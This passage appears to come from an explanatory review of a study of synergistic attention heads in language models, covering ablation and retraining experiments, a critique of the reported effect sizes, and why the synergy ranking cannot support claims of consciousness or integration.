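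The researchers then switched off the most synergistic heads, which changed the models' output more than switching off random heads. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter lowered scores on a mathematics test more than adding noise to random or redundant heads. They also retrained only half of the heads in a small Qwen mathematics model. With reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, training the synergistic half worked better than training a random or redundant half, but with supervised training on worked examples, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

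The interventions are good evidence that the ranking identifies heads that matter for performance. The retraining result is less certain, because it comes from one model and five runs per method. Its reported effect sizes, 1.4 against random heads and 5.0 against redundant ones, are the difference divided by the spread between runs, so a modest gain in accuracy can produce a very large effect size if the runs vary little.

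Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues present synergy as a property of intelligence. Their introduction mentions consciousness as an example of what integrated information might explain in brains, but they don't claim in the abstract or the experiments that the models are conscious. Their ranking couldn't support that claim either. It only orders a model's heads relative to one another, so it shows where synergy is concentrated but not how much there is, and it can't show that one model is more integrated than another. It also covers only pairs of heads, because a decomposition over all of them is intractable, as *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) notes. Like Luppi's whole-brain average, it can't show whether the system is a single whole or several separate parts.
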